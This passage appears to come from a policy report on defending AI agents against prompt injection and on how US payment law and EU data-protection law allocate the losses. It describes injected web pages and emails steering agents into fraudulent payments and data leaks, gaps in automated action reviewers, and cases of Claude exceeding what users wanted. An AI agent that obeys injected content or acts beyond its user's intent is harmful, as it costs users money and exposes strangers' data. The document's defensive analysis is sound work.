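Defenders of user approval can accept all this evidence and blame the way current products ask for approval. If an agent asked only before irreversible steps and described them in plain language, users would have more time and more reason to read each request. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether a step can be undone.

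Li and colleagues' results give this reply some support. The interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed an attack from 6.3 to 40 per cent when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 9.8 to 50 per cent when it searched the web. It helped much less when the agent compared travel options (7.9 to 15 per cent) or handled email (9.3 to 15 per cent). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the output was to check. A user can easily read through a cover letter, but has to look elsewhere to check a fare.

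Some people already limit their reviews this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story, describes an engineer who lets Claude write code without asking him but goes back to manual review for work that affects other teams. Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its automated check outperformed the testers.

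Asking for approval only before irreversible actions works for payments and deletions, which are fairly rare and easy to describe. It works less well for email, because sent messages can't be taken back and a mail assistant sends many of them. It also fails when the harmful step doesn't look irreversible. In the EchoLeak attack, the data left the company when the program displaying Copilot's answer loaded an image, and no designer would ask users to approve every image.

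### Automated reviewers

A second model could handle routine approvals and leave the difficult ones to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier compares each potentially risky action with what the user has asked for and can block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. In the experiment where the testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them.

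The classifier did less well on dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

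Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded when the models had no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that automated review helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic reviewer.

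Attacks that use false facts are still hard for such a reviewer to catch. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. Hostile content in those results therefore can't mislead the classifier directly, but the classifier also can't check whether the maintainer wrote the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a detail in a tool's output or made it up.

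### Activity records

A readable record of an agent's actions can help a user limit the damage afterwards and find its cause. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that deployers keep audit logs for investigating incidents.

A record that users could check would be much shorter than an agent's full tool history, listing what the agent sent, changed or paid for, and what it had read beforehand. The program that runs the model should write this record from its own data, since the model's account may repeat the attacker's false claims. In the attack where the agent merges a contribution without reviewing it, this record would show that the agent never fetched the code. But a record can't recover stolen data, and it only helps if someone reads it.

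### Narrow permissions

Other protections limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack. The simplest is to remove permissions the agent doesn't need. An agent that operates a computer can often do everything its user can. In tests described in *TClone* (2026), the agent could access more than 100,000 files on an ordinary computer but needed only a tiny fraction of them for its tasks.

Narrowing an agent's permissions protects everyone whose data it can no longer reach, including an employer's clients and the people who wrote the user's emails. It also protects strangers if the deployer removes the tools for contacting or paying them.

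The drawback is that someone has to work out in advance what each task will need. Anthropic describes running an agent in an isolated environment as safe but demanding, because every new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only for the duration of a task, which suits occasional jobs better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar daily from the user's inbox.

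Narrow permissions can't block a harmful action if the task requires that kind of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. An agent that buys office supplies needs access to a payment card, and false information can lead it to buy the wrong thing.

### Separating untrusted content from decisions

CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, tries to stop untrusted content from influencing what the agent does. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how it divides the work:

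1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the details that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each detail to keep track of where it came from.
4. Before calling a tool, the interpreter checks whether its rules allow the tool to use details from that source.

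Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a client's email. An injection in the email can't add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the planning model never reads the email. The injection could still make the second model return the attacker's address. The rules in the fourth step would then have to stop the agent from sending a private report to an address that came from an outsider.

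These rules have substantial drawbacks. Choi and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare several defences against false-data attacks. One, Progent, enforces written limits on what each tool may do. Another adds random labels to data to make the data harder for an attacker to imitate.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% | 86.5% |
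| Random labels | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict rules | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL without the rules still let 25.0 per cent of these attacks succeed, so separating the two models isn't enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with CaMeL blocking every attack when its rules were on but completing far fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the rules it considered were looser. In tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also much slower than simpler defences.

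CaMeL protects anyone who would be harmed by an action its rules forbid, including strangers if the rules cover outgoing messages. It protects less against a misleading summary, because hostile text can still affect what the second model extracts. It can also fail when agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one agent reads hostile text in a database and passes it to an agent that sends email. The email agent's planning model treats the message as a trusted request, and the agent sends private data to the attacker.

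Newer designs may interfere less with an agent's work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that one of them, Randori, achieved near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If independent tests confirm this, the main objection to such systems will be much weaker.

One kind of failure would remain. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a document, anyone who can edit the document can choose the recipient. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently designed systems all have trouble with such cases, because the user has told the agent to follow the untrusted content. A clear approval prompt could help, since a user who knows the supplier might notice an unfamiliar account or an unusual amount.

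### Barring dangerous combinations

Avoiding Willison's lethal trifecta or following Meta's Rule of Two protects a mail assistant's user, and everyone whose information is in the mailbox, against data theft through a stranger's email. But each way of complying removes something people want from the assistant. It can't handle an enquiry from a new customer if it reads email only from trusted senders, and it can't reply to that customer if it writes only to approved recipients.

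Both rules can leave strangers exposed, and Willison's doesn't cover an unwanted purchase. Meta's rule does cover a browser agent logged in to the user's shopping account, since the agent reads untrusted pages, has access to a sensitive account and can spend money. But Meta allows such an agent if a person approves its actions, so the rule relies on approval for the agents that can do the most damage. Claude in Chrome already asked for approval when Choi and colleagues got it to click the wrong button.

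## Who bears the loss and who must be told

If an agent makes a purchase on an attacker's behalf, the loss may fall on the user, or on the merchant if a bank refunds the user and reclaims the money. But a refund usually begins with a complaint, and people complain only about losses they have noticed. A victim who hasn't noticed the loss depends on someone else having a duty to inform them.

Payment law determines who pays for a fraudulent transfer, and largely leaves it to customers to spot the transfer on their statements. Data protection law determines who must tell people that a stranger has their records. Lawmakers wrote both with people in mind, and how they apply to an AI agent is often unclear.

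### A $400 payment under US law

Suppose a user gives a shopping agent their debit card details and asks it to buy a coffee machine. Instructions hidden in a web page get the agent to pay $400 to a fraudster, who sends nothing. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains the rule for banks, and the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give three conditions for an unauthorised transfer:

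- Someone other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The coffee machine payment meets the last condition because the user got nothing for the money. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller steered simulated shoppers towards a working product, so their case probably would not meet it.

The other two conditions are harder to apply because of an exclusion. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave an "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The CFPB's official interpretation (2016) applies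 the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, which leaves the consumer fully liable. The exclusion doesn't cover someone who obtained the card or code by fraud or robbery.

Who bears the $400 therefore depends on how a court or regulator would classify the agent.

| View of the agent | Who made the payment | Who bears the $400 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own tool, like a browser | The user | The user |
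| A holder of the user's card, like a relative who borrowed it | The agent, or the company that runs it | The user, until they notify the bank |
| A tool that the fraudster has taken over, like a hacked phone | The fraudster | The bank, except for a small share |

One of the CFPB's examples supports treating a hijacked agent like a hacked phone. A consumer gives their card details to a payment company to use a mobile wallet, and a fraudster hacks the phone and pays from the wallet. The CFPB counts the payment as unauthorised, although the consumer willingly shared the card details. However, the hacker operates the wallet himself, whereas an attacker who uses a hostile web page only supplies text, and the agent makes the payment with access the user gave it. A bank could say this is more like a relative who borrows the card and falls for a scam.

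The comparison with the phone seems better, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. But the company that runs the agent is an organisation, so if it stores the card details, the bank could argue that the user gave the card to the company.

If the transfer counts as unauthorised, the user bears little of the loss. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) gives the limits as $50 for a consumer who reports within two business days and $500 after that. The higher limit applies to further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented, so the user should lose no more than $50 on a single payment. Even a careless consumer, such as one who writes the PIN on the card, keeps this protection, and no contract can take it away.

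The user has 60 days from the bank statement to report the payment, even if they don't understand what happened. A $400 payment may look normal to someone who was expecting to buy a coffee machine. If they miss the deadline and the agent keeps paying the fraudster, their liability for payments made after the deadline has no limit. The bank must investigate any report it receives in time, but its records may show only that the card was valid. The evidence of a hijacking is in the agent's history, which the bank doesn't have.

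### Guidance from regulators, courts and card networks

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" because a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may end up paying for agents' errors. Goodwin's rule is convincing when an agent misreads the user's instructions, but less so when a criminal who never had the user's permission hijacks the agent and decides where the money goes.

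Regulators haven't resolved the disagreement. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US retail banking trade group, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and reports that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance. Chargeflow, which sells merchants protection against payment disputes, still found none from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in November. Chargeflow also reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on agents, but that he warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

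The closest court ruling is about access to computers, not payments. Amazon sued Perplexity under a US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping on Amazon's site. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted an order barring the agent from the site. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the judges considered the agent a tool, not a person, under that law, and held that the user was accessing Amazon. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges noted "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for agents.

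If courts applied this reasoning to payments, the agent couldn't be the "person" to whom the user gave the card, but courts would still have to decide whether the user or the fraudster was using the tool. The judges ruled only on access under the anti-hacking law and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for other civil wrongs (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Amazon has asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*).

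Visa has gone further than the regulators. According to Chargeflow, its October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for anything an "Agentic Payment Provider" does. Read literally, this would leave the user with the $400 loss. But Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions in its network, and a private contract can't reduce a consumer's rights under Regulation E. Visa also requires agents to use only criteria that the cardholder has set, and an agent that pays a fraudster for nothing has presumably broken that requirement. The rules contain no dispute procedure for agents, so a bank would have to handle a hijacking under an existing dispute category.

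The user's protection also depends on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks voluntarily offer more protection than the law requires, while newer payment systems, such as those using cryptocurrency, may offer less. An agent looking for the lowest price might choose one of the newer systems. The fake licence page that Zscaler found accepted both cards and cryptocurrency, so two users who lost the same amount could have had very different chances of a refund.

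### The same payment in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The directive lets someone else start the payment on the payer's behalf, so it matters less whether an agent is a person. The dispute would be over what the consent covered. The user could argue that they agreed to buy a coffee machine, not to give a stranger $400. The bank could reply that the user let the agent choose the seller, and the agent chose badly.

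The bank has to prove that the user authorised the payment, and a record showing that someone used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough. If it can't, it must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. The user may have to bear up to €50 if someone stole or misappropriated the card, or the whole loss if they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank might argue that giving card details to an agent that reads the open web is gross negligence, though this would be hard to maintain if the bank promotes such agents. Users must report an unauthorised payment promptly once they know about it, and within 13 months. This gives a user who hasn't noticed the payment much more time than the 60 days allowed in the US.

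Asking users to approve each payment can reduce the number of thefts, but it can also move the remaining losses from the bank to the user. Users miss many attacks, and someone who approves a payment to a fraudster has arguably authorised it. Chargeflow reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in the United States in November 2026, requires approval of each payment with a face scan or similar check.

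CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from a Brussels think tank, finds that existing EU rules barely address how to divide the risk between consumer, agent provider and seller. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would settle only part of this. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), from an Irish law firm, explains that consumers could choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, some purchases or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

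This disclosure rule wouldn't cover the seller in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because that seller pays the agent's provider nothing. William Fry points out that the proposed ban on manipulative design doesn't mention sellers who hide instructions for agents on a product page. Under the proposal, national law would also determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

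### A leak of customer records

In the second example, a shop in Ireland uses an assistant to answer customers' emails. A hostile email gets the assistant to send 3,000 customers' names, addresses and order histories to an outsider. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this is a personal data breach. The main duties fall on the shop because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that runs the assistant on the shop's behalf is a processor.

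- **Article 33.** The shop must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it takes longer, it must explain why. A processor that discovers the breach must tell the shop without undue delay.
- **Article 34.** If the breach is likely to cause a high risk to the people affected, the shop must tell them too, without undue delay and in plain language. It must describe the breach, the likely consequences and what it is doing about them.

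Records that reveal an illness or contain bank details would probably create a high risk. A list of people who bought coffee machines might not. In that case, the shop would have to tell the authority, but it would have to tell customers only if the authority ordered it to. The shop also doesn't have to notify customers if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable. That exception is unlikely to help after a hijacking, because the assistant needs to read the records and can send them out as ordinary text.

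Other victims have no such right to be told. The GDPR protects personal data, so it doesn't cover an employer's stolen source code. It also exempts purely personal activities, so a private user whose assistant leaks a friend's letter generally has no duty under the GDPR to tell the friend. The company providing the assistant may have duties of its own.

### When nobody notices the leak

The 72 hours begin when the shop becomes aware of the breach, not when the data leaks. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national authorities, says in its guidelines that a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that hears of a possible breach may investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin.

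| Day | What happens | The 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant sends out the records and its reply mentions nothing unusual | Not running |
| 40 | A customer asks the shop why a stranger knows what they bought | Not running during a short investigation |
| 42 | The shop finds the message in the assistant's history | Start |
| 45 | The shop must have notified the authority, where feasible | End |

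For the first 41 days, the shop has no duty to tell anyone, although the outsider can use the data the whole time. The assistant's history contains the evidence from the first day, but the shop can't be reasonably certain of anything based on a record nobody has read.

Article 32 partly closes this gap by requiring appropriate security, which the Board takes to include the ability to detect breaches. A shop that never checks what its assistant sends may therefore be breaking the law even if it has no breach to report. But the authority is unlikely to find out unless someone complains. A company that monitors its agents well will find, and have to report, more breaches than one that doesn't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, but neither change would help with undetected breaches.

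### Arguments for placing the loss on each party

The argument for leaving the loss with users is that they knew the risk when they chose to use an agent, gave it access and enjoyed the convenience. They may also take more care if they have something to lose. But knowing that agents can be hijacked isn't the same as agreeing to an attack they can't see. The argument also doesn't justify leaving strangers with a loss, because they never accepted the risk.

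Regulation E is a useful precedent because it protects even careless consumers. The Consumer Bankers Association says the regulation gave people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The association represents the banks that pay for much of this protection, so it has little reason to exaggerate the benefits.

A deployer controls the agent's permissions and can often prevent harm even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. The Irish shop could have limited its assistant's access to the record of the customer who wrote the email. If deployers had to compensate everyone affected, they would also have a financial reason to protect strangers. But many deployers can't judge the risk. A small shop that buys a ready-made assistant doesn't know how often the model follows injected instructions, and may not be able to change what the assistant can access. NIST's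 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks what documentation developers could give companies that build on their models to help them manage such risks.

The developer can prevent attacks on many deployers at once by improving the model, and can spread the cost of the remaining losses across its users. If 1,000 of its 200,000 users each lose $400, the $400,000 comes to $2 per user, which it could add to the price or spend on insurance. But the developer may not control which tools a deployer connects, and a company that lets anyone download its model can't collect the $2. Insurance may also cost more than $2 per user, because a new attack could work on every copy of a model in the same week, and insurers rely on their customers not all claiming at once.

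For leaks and harm to strangers, the deployer seems the best party to pay first, because it controls the permissions and is often the only company the victim can identify. It should then be able to recover money from a developer that concealed a weakness or failed to fix it. Article 82 of the GDPR already lets a victim claim the full damage from any controller or processor responsible for it, and lets that company reclaim the others' shares. The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes a similar right for traders. For card payments, the bank is a better first payer, because the user already knows how to reach it and it can sometimes reverse the payment.

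### Security tasks and providers' terms

In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility and divides the work among five groups.

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Developers | Anticipate how others will use their models, assess the general risks, and keep improving defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| Deployers | Isolate agents, restrict their access, check inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour, and keep audit logs where appropriate |
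| Providers of tools and of the software around the model | Supply components that developers and deployers build into agents |
| Third parties, such as merchants and websites | May be able to detect the limits of an agent's authority |
| Users | Decide what to use agents for, and grant or revoke permissions |

An honest merchant that could see the limits of an agent's authority might refuse an order that exceeds them. In the coffee machine example, the merchant is the fraudster, so the bank or the card network would have to check the order against those limits.

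The Forum mostly describes what each party can do rather than what it must do, and it doesn't assign anyone to inform or compensate victims. As an industry body for developers, it has an interest in presenting security as everyone's job, although developers do depend on deployers to limit what agents can access.

OpenAI's December 2024 terms for consumers outside Europe limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a term, a free user who lost $400 could recover at most $100 from the company, and a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. The limit doesn't affect the user's claim against their bank, and it doesn't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as the Irish shop's customers.
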